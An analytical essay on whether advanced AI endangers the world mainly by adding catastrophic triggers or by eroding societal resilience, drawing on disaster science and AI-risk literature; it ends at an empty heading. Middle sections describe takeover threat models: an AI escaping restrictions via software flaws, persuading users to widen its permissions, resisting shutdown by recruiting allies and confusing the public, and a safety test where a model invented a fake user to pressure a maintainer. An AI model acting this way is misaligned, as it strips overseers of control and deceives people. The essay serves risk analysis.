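# Does advanced AI endanger the world mainly by adding triggers or by eroding resilience?

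## What counts as a trigger and what counts as vulnerability

A global catastrophe usually needs a trigger that starts it and a society that fails to contain it. A new virus may infect one village or most of the world, depending partly on the virus and partly on hospitals, air travel and how governments respond. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could add triggers, for instance by helping people mount cyberattacks or engineer pathogens, or by acting against its own operators. It could also weaken containment, for instance by leaving leaders less time to decide or by corrupting the information that they and the public rely on. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger. Governments should concentrate on restricting dangerous capabilities if AI mostly adds triggers, but put more of their money into hospitals, crisis hotlines and reliable news if it mostly weakens containment.

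A catastrophe here means an event that kills 10 to 25 percent of humanity or causes civilization to collapse, a threshold that *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) takes from earlier work. With roughly eight billion people alive, the lower end is 800 million deaths. An argument about catastrophe does not automatically apply to human extinction. A breakdown of food supply and government could kill a quarter of humanity and still leave six billion people, whereas extinction requires something that reaches everyone. Weak hospitals and distrusted governments plausibly matter a great deal for catastrophe, but it is less obvious how much they matter for extinction.

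### The vocabulary of disaster science

Disaster science has agreed terms for most of the distinction between triggers and vulnerability. A working group of governments drew them up, the United Nations published them in December 2016, and the UN General Assembly (2017) endorsed them two months later. Under these definitions, a disaster is a serious disruption of a society caused by hazardous events interacting with "conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity".

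In this report, a *trigger* is a fast event of any origin, lasting seconds to weeks, that can start a catastrophe. The UN's related term is *hazard*, which covers any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, damage or disruption. The standard catalogue of hazards is the *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), published by the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council (ISC). It ranges from meteorite impacts to permafrost loss and has seven entries for cyber hazards, including malware and supply chain attacks. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) gives the final count as 281. The UN's term is too broad for a question about AI because it includes processes that last for decades. It is also too narrow, because although the catalogue has a conflict cluster that includes civil unrest, the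 UN's official note on the term excludes armed conflict, one of the main things people fear AI might start.

*Exposure* means the people, systems and assets that an event can reach. The UN's definition refers to people and assets in "hazard-prone areas", which suits floods better than malware, because malicious code can reach a hospital on another continent. *Vulnerability* means the standing conditions that make a society more likely to suffer badly from a given trigger. The UN's definition covers physical, social, economic and environmental conditions.

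*Resilience* is a society's ability to absorb a shock, recover from it and adapt. Part of it is *coping capacity*, the resources and systems for responding immediately after a shock, such as hospital beds, fire crews and backup power. The UN's definition of coping capacity also includes managing adverse conditions in normal times. *Adaptive capacity* covers the policies and institutions that lower risk over the medium and long term, such as building codes or a vaccine research programme. The UN list has no entry for adaptive capacity, but it is worth separating from coping capacity because a country can respond well to emergencies without learning from them.

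UNDRR and ISC write that nobody has done comparable work to standardize exposure and vulnerability. Analysts therefore have an official list of the hazards that can strike a society but not of its weaknesses, which makes the two hard to compare, including for the makers of composite indices (single scores built from many indicators).

### Stress, trigger and crisis

The UN vocabulary also has a term for slow forces such as poverty and climate change, "underlying disaster risk drivers", but it does not explain how a slow force and a sudden event combine. The Stress-Trigger-Crisis model from the Cascade Institute, a research centre at Royal Roads University in Canada, does explain this, and Lawrence and colleagues set it out in full. A *stress* is a slow process that wears down a system's resilience over years or decades. Their examples include growing inequality, climate heating and heavy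 debt across an economy.

They picture a system as a ball in a basin. Everyday shocks push the ball up the sides, and stabilizing processes bring it back down. Stress makes the basin shallower, so a push that once moved the ball partway up the side now sends it over the rim. The system then enters a crisis, a period of instability that harms many people and lasts until the ball rolls back or settles in another basin. The new basin may be better or worse than the old one, and could, for example, be a stable system of poverty and repression.

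Their diagram multiplies stress by trigger because both are necessary in the model. Without a trigger to push it, the ball stays in even a shallow basin, and a deep basin holds it against most pushes. The Cascade researchers nevertheless put most of their effort into stresses, mainly because stresses are easier to track and forecast. This focus does not show that stresses contribute more than triggers to any particular crisis.

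The school's favourite illustration is wildfire, where lightning is the trigger and drought is the stress. In *Let's avoid 'trigger fixation'*, Lawrence and Homer-Dixon criticize Ontario premier Doug Ford for attributing the province's 2023 fires to lightning and careless campers. They concede that Ford was not entirely wrong, since lightning and campfires do start fires every year.

In *Drivers and Impacts of the Record-Breaking 2023 Wildfire Season in Canada*, Jain, Barber and colleagues (2024) report about 6,700 ignitions across the country, fewer than the usual 8,000 or so. Lightning detections were the third lowest since 1998. Yet 834 fires grew past 200 hectares, compared with an average of 320, and 15 million hectares burned, compared with an average of 2.1 million. Dividing large fires by ignitions gives about 12 percent for 2023 and about 4 percent for a normal year, so each ignition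 was about three times as likely as usual to become a large fire. This comparison is rough because the averages cover different periods.

The reasons were that drought and early snowmelt had dried out the ground fuels, and hot, dry weather persisted for months. *Human driven climate change increased the likelihood of the 2023 record area burned in Canada* estimates, using climate models, that human influence on the climate more than doubled the likelihood of such a large burned area in the east and southwest. However, some storms lit more fires at once than crews could attack, and Jain and colleagues trace 30 percent of the total burned area to lightning on four days. The timing of triggers can therefore matter as much as their number.

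COVID-19 is the other standard example. The trigger was the SARS-CoV-2 virus's jump to humans and its first rapid spread. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, name several stresses that helped turn the outbreak into a pandemic: widening contact between people and animals, fast global transport, and the poor condition of many healthcare facilities. A diagram in Lawrence, Shipman and Homer-Dixon (2024), *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis*, adds chronic underfunding and burnout among health workers.

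These stresses had different effects. Fast transport raised exposure, since the virus could reach more people before anyone noticed it. Underfunded hospitals had low coping capacity. Contact with animals counts as a stress because it is a slow process, but its main effect is to produce more triggers, by making viruses jump to humans more often. The Cascade guide has a separate diagram for stresses that generate triggers. With enough adaptive capacity, health systems could have come out of the pandemic better prepared, but Lawrence and colleagues think they went back to roughly where they had been, with more exhausted staff and more vaccine misinformation.

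### A test for sorting AI's effects

If a slow process can either weaken a society or multiply the triggers it faces, then we can't classify an effect of AI by its speed. In the Cascade Institute's work, Lawrence and colleagues list the "propagation of artificial intelligence" as one of 14 global stresses. Under that heading they put cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioterrorism, which are triggers, alongside misinformation and military miscalculation, which mostly make other triggers more dangerous. Calling AI a stress therefore doesn't tell us whether a given effect is a trigger or a vulnerability.

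A better test is to imagine the same triggers, of the same kinds and sizes and at the same times, with and without AI. If AI changes the chance that those triggers end in catastrophe, it affects vulnerability. If it changes only how often triggers occur, it affects the trigger rate.

The test separates the *trigger rate*, which is the number of potential triggers of a given kind each year, from the *escalation probability*, which is the chance that a trigger, once it has occurred, grows into a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten dangerous military standoffs occur in a decade and that each has a 1 in 100 chance of ending in nuclear war. If AI raises that chance to 2 in 100, it has increased vulnerability, whereas if it leads to twenty standoffs at the old odds, it has increased the trigger rate. Either change roughly doubles the danger, since the usual formula for risk multiplies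 the two quantities, so you could not tell from a count of wars alone which had changed.

The word "potential" matters in that definition. In the Cascade model, an event counts as a trigger only if it tips the system into crisis, so the same shock would not count in a resilient system. By that usage, a society that grew weaker would appear to suffer more triggers even if the shocks hitting it had not changed. The trigger rate therefore has to include shocks that could have caused a crisis but did not.

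In this test, vulnerability means everything that shapes events after the trigger, including exposure and coping capacity. A more contagious pathogen is a different and larger trigger, so it counts toward the trigger rate. Swamping counts toward the trigger rate too. If AI produces so many attacks at once that responders cannot keep up, each attack becomes more likely to succeed, much as in the Canadian lightning storms. But the extra attacks cause this effect, and it disappears if the stream of attacks is held fixed.

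The test fails in one kind of case, when the trigger is only the last increment of a stress. Lawrence and colleagues point out that this sometimes happens, as when a final bit of warming tips part of the climate system into a new state. Similarly, if minor scandals wore down public trust in official warnings over ten years until one more destroyed what was left, there would be no separate set of triggers to hold fixed.

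### Four hard cases

A false report, written by an AI system, that a rival's forces are preparing to attack can be a trigger or add to vulnerability, depending on when it arrives. If it arrives in a calm week and sets off a confrontation that would not otherwise have happened, it is a new trigger. If it arrives during a standoff and leads a government to believe that war has become unavoidable, it adds to vulnerability by raising the chance that an existing trigger escalates. Fabricated reports can also add to vulnerability more slowly, whatever their timing, because officials who have seen many of them may discount a true one.

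If AI shortens the time leaders have to make military decisions, it adds vulnerability, because time to check a warning is a form of coping capacity. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was a potential trigger that did not escalate. It was not a crisis in the Cascade sense, because it created an acute risk of nuclear war without the harm itself. If AI leaves leaders in a similar standoff with minutes where their predecessors had days, the potential trigger is the same, but the chance of a fatal mistake is probably higher. The test does not determine whether AI will shorten or lengthen decision time, and software that sorts sensor data quickly might give a president more time to think. If an automated weapon opens fire on its own, however, AI has supplied the trigger.

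The spread of pathogen-design skill affects the trigger rate, because it increases the number of people who might attempt a release. For a given number and kind of releases, it doesn't change whether hospitals and health agencies contain them, unless the same skill also speeds up vaccines, in which case it lowers the escalation probability too. Lawrence and colleagues treat this dispersal of destructive power as a stress. It does resemble vulnerability in that it is lasting and builds up gradually, and a world where thousands of people could make a dangerous virus sounds vulnerable in the ordinary sense.

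Software flaws are confusing to classify partly because "vulnerability" in computing means a flaw that an attacker can exploit. If AI finds such a flaw in a power company's control software and an attacker learns of it, the attacker gains a new way to attack. The attack is a trigger, so the flaw is a source of triggers. Society's vulnerability, in the disaster-science sense, depends on what happens once the power fails, such as whether hospitals have fuel for their generators and how long repairs take. If the software's maker uses AI to find and repair the flaw first, AI has removed a trigger. If thousands of companies run the same code, one attack can reach all of them, and that exposure counts as vulnerability.

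One AI system can add triggers and erode resilience at the same time. For example, attackers might use a general-purpose model to find ways into a power grid while the grid's operators use the same model to run it. The attackers' use leads to more attacks, and the operators' reliance makes each successful attack more damaging, because staff who have not balanced the grid by hand for years will take longer to restore it. Lawrence and colleagues make both points in a single sentence on automated infrastructure and cybersecurity. The test therefore has to be applied to each effect separately, and the two effects may go in opposite directions. A model that helps the grid company repair its software faster than attackers can break in lowers the trigger rate, while the operators' dependence on the model makes a successful attack worse.

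## The view that AI endangers the world mainly by adding triggers

People who hold this view expect a catastrophe to come from one event that no society could absorb, such as the release of an engineered pathogen or an AI system's seizure of power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls that route a *decisive pathway*, as opposed to an *accumulative pathway* of many smaller disruptions. The case has two premises and a conclusion:

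1. AI makes kinds of event possible that could not happen before.
2. Some of these events are large enough to overwhelm any level of resilience that a society could realistically reach.
3. So the number and size of the events decide whether a catastrophe happens.

The conclusion depends mostly on premise 2. If good hospitals and competent governments could contain even the worst of the new events, the quality of those institutions would matter as much as the number of events.

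### The urn of inventions

The best-known general version of the argument is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

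Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easier to make. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could ban the research and confiscate glass and batteries, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the physics and plenty of the materials would remain. A few people in every large population would try it out of hatred, greed, delusion or curiosity, and hundreds of cities would burn.

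Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it is unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

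Despite its name, Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is mostly about triggers. The three features of the default condition affect whether somebody carries out an attack, not how well people cope afterwards. Better policing, for example, would mean fewer triggers. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can end a dangerous period by making the damage tolerable, but he suspects that no such protection is possible against nuclear weapons.

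Bostrom also compares two weapons that each take five semi-skilled people a year to build. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen and one release is enough to kill billions, civilization would probably fall within a few years, because a single group would have to succeed only once. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. Society is equally resilient in both cases, so the size of the event seems to determine the outcome. However, Bostrom stipulates that one release kills billions, which assumes that nobody contains it, so the example illustrates premise 2 but doesn't support it.

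One of Bostrom's black balls fits the opposing view better. Suppose a new technology let a nuclear power find and destroy all of a rival's missile submarines. Each side would have a reason to fire first in any standoff, so by the test set out earlier, the technology would add vulnerability. Bostrom writes that AI, together with better sensors and drones, already threatens to undermine deterrence for states with small arsenals.

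### Takeover by AI

When holders of the trigger view speak of an event that would overwhelm any society, they most often mean an AI takeover. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Such a loss can happen only once, so nobody could recover or learn from it. Ord estimates the risk from each source separately and puts AI with the wrong goals highest, at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years, against about 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He also considers background conditions, and counts war between great powers as a factor that raises the other risks.

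Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also contributed to a shorter statement of the institute's position, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). *The Problem* argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level and will probably lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including military ones. It also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like current methods.

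They support the claim about speed with the game of Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. This is good evidence that AI progress does not naturally stop at the human level. It is weaker evidence that AI could overpower a country, because Go has fixed rules and a program can easily practise it millions of times.

Paul Christiano makes a similar case in terms of probabilities. He helped invent the standard technique for training AI on human feedback, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and that a person could no more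 stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He puts the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed.

In an interview published a few days later (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano put the risk for the next year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He also gave about a one in three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down. These figures are one expert's judgement, and Christiano told the Toronto audience that it is hard to say exactly what "high" means.

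Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during an AI takeover or soon after, but he thinks a takeover that killed nobody would still end human self-determination. Such a takeover would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, even though it would not kill a tenth of humanity and might not cause civilization to collapse.

His comparison with the US military makes premise 2 true almost by definition, since an event counts as a takeover only once nobody can stop it. It leaves open whether a society could stop the process earlier, and whether its resilience would affect its ability to do so.

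### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) offers a way to test premise 2 for one kind of event at a time. It describes three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts. Response stops a catastrophe from becoming global once it has started. Resilience, in the paper's narrower sense, stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in remote places or have years of stored food.

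An event has to break through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the event gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If, to use invented numbers, c is 10 percent, g is 20 percent and e is 5 percent, the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent. Halving any one factor halves the risk, but a cut of five percentage points halves c and takes only a quarter off g. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which factor a given budget can halve the most times. With a large enough budget, they would fund work on all three factors, because the cheapest improvements to any one of them run out.

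They make an exception when strengthening one layer would be futile. A large asteroid that hits the Earth is almost certain to cause a global catastrophe, so g is close to 1 and very hard to reduce. Money should then go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and securing food for afterwards. Premise 2 amounts to the claim that some AI events are even worse than this, with both g and e close to 1, so that prevention is the only layer worth paying for. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth or a quarter of humanity, the last layer is not part of the calculation, and the premise requires only that g be close to 1.

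The premise looks doubtful for an engineered pandemic. A virus spreads from person to person, which gives health agencies time to act. Because it spreads exponentially, acting early helps far more than acting late. A long incubation period would shorten that time, since the virus could travel widely before anyone noticed. Even so, g depends partly on surveillance, cooperation between governments and trust, which vary a good deal between societies. An attacker might design a pathogen that spreads too fast or too quietly for any of this to matter, but anyone who claims this has to show it for the particular pathogen.

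The premise is more plausible for a hostile AI agent. One of the paper's examples is a system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as a "leverage" risk, one that grows to global scale in very few steps. That leaves few chances to intervene, though blocking even one step would help a great deal. They also class it as an "agency" risk, in which somebody is deliberately trying to reach everyone. Unlike a virus or an asteroid, a hostile agent can anticipate people's survival plans and work against them. The ability that gets it past the response layer may also get it past the resilience layer, so a society could not count on resilience after response had failed.

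### The "state of vulnerability"

Even a hostile or faulty AI system needs some way to affect the world, and at present people mostly decide what it can reach. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, base *The Loss of Control Playbook* on this point. They use "loss of control" for events ranging from severe damage that is hard to contain to human extinction. They argue that such an event needs both a "state of vulnerability" and a catalyst, which they compare to a powder keg and a spark.

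The catalyst is a malfunction, which may be misalignment, where the system's goals depart from what people intended, or a plain fault. For example, a fault in early language models made them explain the word "distribute" when a user asked about a certain rare string of characters, which does no harm in a chat window.

A state of vulnerability exists when a sufficiently capable system has, or could get by itself, enough resources and access to cause a loss of control once it malfunctions. According to Stix and colleagues, that access depends on three things. The *deployment context* is the setting and the task. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps select its targets. *Affordances* are the means available to the system, such as an internet connection or the ability to open accounts with a cloud computing company. *Permissions* are what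 the system is allowed to do with those means. For example, it might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post on it.

This is a serious challenge to premise 2. The more access an AI system has, the more likely a given malfunction is to end in catastrophe, so access counts as vulnerability even though the whole danger comes from AI. A malfunction would be overwhelming only because people had connected the system to something that could do overwhelming damage.

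Stix and colleagues take little comfort from this. They expect companies and armies to grant AI systems more and more access, because access makes capable systems more useful and because competitors will grant it too. Once a state of vulnerability exists, safety depends on every serious malfunction being prevented or contained. They liken each deployment to a roll of the dice, since the risk changes whenever the system or its access does. They give no odds, but as an illustration, if each of a hundred deployments carried an independent 1 percent chance of losing control, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 63 percent.

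### Could an AI system create the vulnerability itself?

The obvious reply is that a capable enough system would not need people to give it access. Alongside the human-led route to a state of vulnerability, Stix and colleagues themselves describe an AI-led one, in which a system gets around its restrictions, for instance by exploiting software flaws to obtain resources nobody meant it to have. It might also persuade poorly informed users to grant it more permissions. Their definition covers any system that *could* acquire the access it needs, so a capable enough system creates the state of vulnerability as soon as it is running, however tightly its operators have restricted it. The only way to avoid the vulnerability is then not to run the system, and the dispute with the trigger view mostly disappears.

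Christiano described to the Toronto audience how this might work in politics. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI system resisting control could "recruit human allies" and play people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, the system could confuse the public about whether they were seeing an AI out of control or a government or company abusing AI. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who hosted the lectures, compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". Christiano gave the example of a recent safety test in which a Claude model invented a fake user to pressure a software maintainer.

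In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), Jake Steckler disputes that such behaviour foreshadows the overthrow of governments, arguing that seizing military power is much harder than many AI safety researchers suggest. He takes poorly controlled AI seriously, particularly in armed forces, but expects it to cause large-scale harm well short of a takeover. He quotes a scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which people hand over more and more work until a swarm of rogue agents controls an AI company, and "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems". That dependence makes it possible for the agents to seize power, so even in Cotra's scenario people create much of the vulnerability by handing over the work.

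The same is partly true of the scheme Christiano describes. A system that sets people against each other needs conflicts to exploit, and it could probably spread confusion more easily where citizens already distrust their government. Strict limits on access, trusted officials and staff who can run essential services without AI could therefore determine whether a system only somewhat more capable than its opponents succeeds. These defenses might only delay a vastly more capable system, because every society has some conflicts and some flawed software. Nobody knows how much more capable a system must be before they can only delay it, and no one can find out by experiment until such a system exists.

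The speed of AI progress also matters. Christiano describes a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to "superhuman" in a few months. Governments cannot rebuild public trust or retrain a power grid's staff in that time, so resilience would help only if they had built it beforehand. If progress is slower, systems will spend longer at levels of capability where resilience still works, and people will have more chances to learn from smaller failures. Premise 2 is therefore most convincing for a superintelligence that arrives suddenly, and much less convincing for other AI triggers.

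### What the view implies for policy

If the number and size of triggers determine the outcome, governments should limit which dangerous capabilities anyone develops and who can obtain them. Keeping a model that can design pathogens away from the public would stop most would-be attackers, but it would not prevent a takeover by a system still inside the company that built it. Reducing that danger requires limits on development itself.

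Christiano wants developers to slow down immediately by "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models" until better safeguards exist. In the interview with Patel, he argued that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence while the companies were still building it, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. Bensinger and colleagues also think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe.

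To prevent misuse, Bostrom suggests controlling equipment and information. For example, a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. He also recommends slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first.

He expects much less from trying to reduce the number of people who want to cause mass destruction. He estimates that halving that number would cut the risk from technologies of the "easy nukes" kind by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a technology that does not exist yet would take one attacker or many thousands. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed is between half the original number and all of it. That interval spans about 0.3 of an order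 of magnitude, which is 10 percent of a range of three orders and 5 percent of a range of six.

If a technology would let a single attacker cause a catastrophe with materials found everywhere, Bostrom sees no general solution short of extremely effective policing, backed by global governance so that no state can opt out. He imagines everyone wearing a device that films them continuously while AI checks the footage, and estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could help a despotic government stay in power, and does not claim that the benefits outweigh this risk. But a government could not wait for such a technology to appear before deciding whether to build the system, because the warning might come only hours or days ahead and the system would take years to build.

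Even on the trigger view, some spending on resilience makes sense. Bostrom's own list of protective work to speed up includes outbreak monitoring, public health capacity and better air filters. If these improved enough, health systems might be able to contain a pathogen that would overwhelm them today.

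## The view that AI endangers the world mainly by eroding resilience

Health systems can also deteriorate, and one that got bad enough might fail to contain a pathogen that it could contain today. Some researchers think AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe in a similar way, by weakening economies, governments and public trust over many years until a shock that people would once have survived causes a collapse.

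### Many small harms and one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024) gives the fullest version of the argument in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under her accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many disruptions that are each too small to threaten civilization but together wear down society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

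Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system causes the catastrophe. It could reach almost every part of the economy and infrastructure, and its power would reinforce its own growth, with nothing to check it. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the disruption comes from many lesser systems, such as personal assistants, trading software and surveillance tools. Each affects a few sectors, and the damage passes from one sector to the next. Society partly recovers from some of the setbacks, but each new disruption is harder to correct than the last.

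In this account, feedback loops cause much of the erosion. For example, a government might use AI to watch its citizens more closely, the citizens might resist, and the government might respond with still more surveillance. Each round would weaken democratic institutions, although no single round would look like a disaster.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The story is set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life.

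By then, deepfakes and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use networks of them to attack power grids and communications. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships practise mass surveillance, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching.

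The economy is also in bad shape in this thought experiment, whose figures are not forecasts. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems, and AI trading software makes markets unstable.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets crash and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order, while AI errors that used to be minor spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh writes that recovery would then be extremely hard and civilization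 might collapse for good.

### A very large trigger

Kasirzadeh argues that once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" could bring it down. But her own story ends with a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be an enormous shock to any society, including one with honest media and full employment. AI also drives the attack, so it supplies the trigger as well as the weakness. Someone who thinks triggers matter most could accept every detail of the story and reply that stopping the attack would have prevented the catastrophe.

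We can judge how much the erosion contributed by imagining the same attack on a society where AI had not already damaged trust, jobs and markets. If that healthier society would have restored power and kept the peace, the erosion turned a terrible month into the end of civilization, but if the blackout would have ruined it too, the erosion hardly mattered. The answer probably depends on how long the power stays off. A society with trust and working institutions could get through a few days without electricity, but if the attackers destroyed equipment that takes a year to replace, even a very cohesive society would run short of food and clean water.

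Part of the build-up also raises the trigger rate, because laboratories that make deadlier pathogens lead to more attacks, as do networks of hijacked devices. Manipulation, distrust and economic decline are better examples of growing vulnerability. The story therefore shows how erosion could make an attack worse, but it doesn't show that erosion is the larger danger.

The view would be stronger with a smaller trigger, because small shocks are usually much more common than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shock of size 1 hits a society every year and that shocks ten times larger come a tenth as often. If only a shock of size 1,000 can make the society collapse, it would collapse about once in a thousand years on average. If erosion means a shock of size 100 is enough, it would collapse about once a century, even though the shocks have not changed.

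Nobody has shown that AI could make the whole world that fragile. Kasirzadeh claims only that there is "no inherent reason" to think her hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she asks researchers to give both equal attention.

### "Trigger fixation"

Lawrence and Homer-Dixon of the Cascade Institute go further, calling stresses "ultimately far more important" than triggers. They use "trigger fixation" to mean explaining a crisis by the event that set it off, and think people do this because triggers are recent, visible and often somebody's fault. For example, people still argue about whether COVID-19 came from a market or a laboratory, but say much less about the growing contact between people and wild animals that makes such outbreaks more likely. Blaming a trigger also spares leaders from expensive work such as cutting emissions or repairing health services.

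The main argument for focusing on stresses is that a worsening stress makes a crisis more likely whichever trigger occurs. Reducing a stress therefore gives some protection against many triggers, including ones nobody has thought of. Lawrence and colleagues add that analysts can track stresses, whereas the time and place of a trigger are largely random.

In their list of 14 global stresses, AI is one of the four that affect the most systems, along with climate heating, changing energy supply and political polarization. Each of these affects six of the nine global systems in their scheme, although Lawrence and colleagues note that this count measures breadth and not severity. They describe these effects of AI:

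- **Infrastructure:** operators of hospitals, energy systems and supply chains hand control to software whose workings they can't inspect.
- **Economy:** AI displaces workers, widens inequality and may make financial markets more opaque and easier to manipulate. The International Labour Organization estimates, however, that only one in four people work in an occupation currently exposed to displacement.
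- **World order:** an arms race in AI puts pressure on governments to drop precautions, and makes miscalculation more likely if one of them achieves a breakthrough.
- **Social order and governance:** misinformation weakens trust in institutions, and governments can use AI to monitor their citizens and control information.
- **Energy and food:** data centres push up the demand for electricity, by an estimated 160 percent by 2030, and may compete with farms for water.

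Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI's spread through farming and industry could weaken ecosystems and the communities that depend on them, for instance by eroding local and Indigenous knowledge. They drew on a literature review and six interviews, so they identify a possible effect but don't measure it.

Many of these effects are plausible, but the argument from tracking works less well for AI than for drought. The data sources that Lawrence and colleagues recommend for AI are mostly databases of AI incidents, a tracker of cyberattacks and an index of AI companies' safety practices. An analyst who used these sources would learn a lot about triggers but little about whether a hospital could function without its software or whether the public would believe an evacuation order.

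AI's triggers are also more predictable than lightning. Canadian researchers could count the lightning strikes in each fire season, although nobody could say where the next one would fall. Analysts can likewise count AI-assisted attacks, and before releasing a model, a company can test whether it helps people design pathogens. Human attackers also choose when to attack, and may wait until a society is already in trouble. This gives some support to the Cascade view, because a weakened society might attract more attacks as well as suffer more from each one.

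### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, brought disaster science into the study of existential risk well before the current debate about AI. They criticized the field for concentrating on spectacular events that could kill everyone directly, and proposed a broader formula:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

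The three terms have roughly their usual meanings in disaster science. In Liu and colleagues' example, an earthquake threatens a city only if the city's buildings can collapse and the city is in an earthquake zone.

Liu and colleagues accept that a large enough hazard, possibly including a superintelligence, could cause an existential catastrophe by itself, but they deny that such a hazard is necessary. Studies of past civilizations suggest that some declined slowly, through many interacting problems, before a fairly small shock ended them. A collapse still needs a trigger, but the trigger might be a minor event, or many minor events that nobody notices.

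Proponents of this view make an exception for hazards so enormous that vulnerability hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that goes wrong and makes our part of space uninhabitable. Their dispute with people who fear an AI takeover is largely about whether a hostile superintelligence would be such a hazard.

The paper also sorts vulnerabilities by their origin, which helps to show who could remove them. Some come with being human, such as our need for food and air, and no law can change them. Others exist because nobody has acted, such as our lack of a defence against asteroids. Careless action creates more, as when computers all over the world use chips with the same security flaw. Governments maintain some on purpose. For example, an intelligence agency may keep a software flaw secret to use against a rival, which leaves its own country's infrastructure open to the same attack.

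AI can reduce a hazard and increase a vulnerability at the same time. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also find hidden nuclear weapons and so weaken deterrence, a danger Bostrom mentions too. Liu and colleagues also worry that unemployment, propaganda and cyberattacks could frighten the public into supporting rushed regulation, or damage international cooperation so badly that governments could no longer deal with pandemics or climate change.

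This is a good reason to study vulnerability and exposure as well as hazards, but not to rank them above hazards, because multiplying the three factors gives none of them priority.

### Erosion without a trigger

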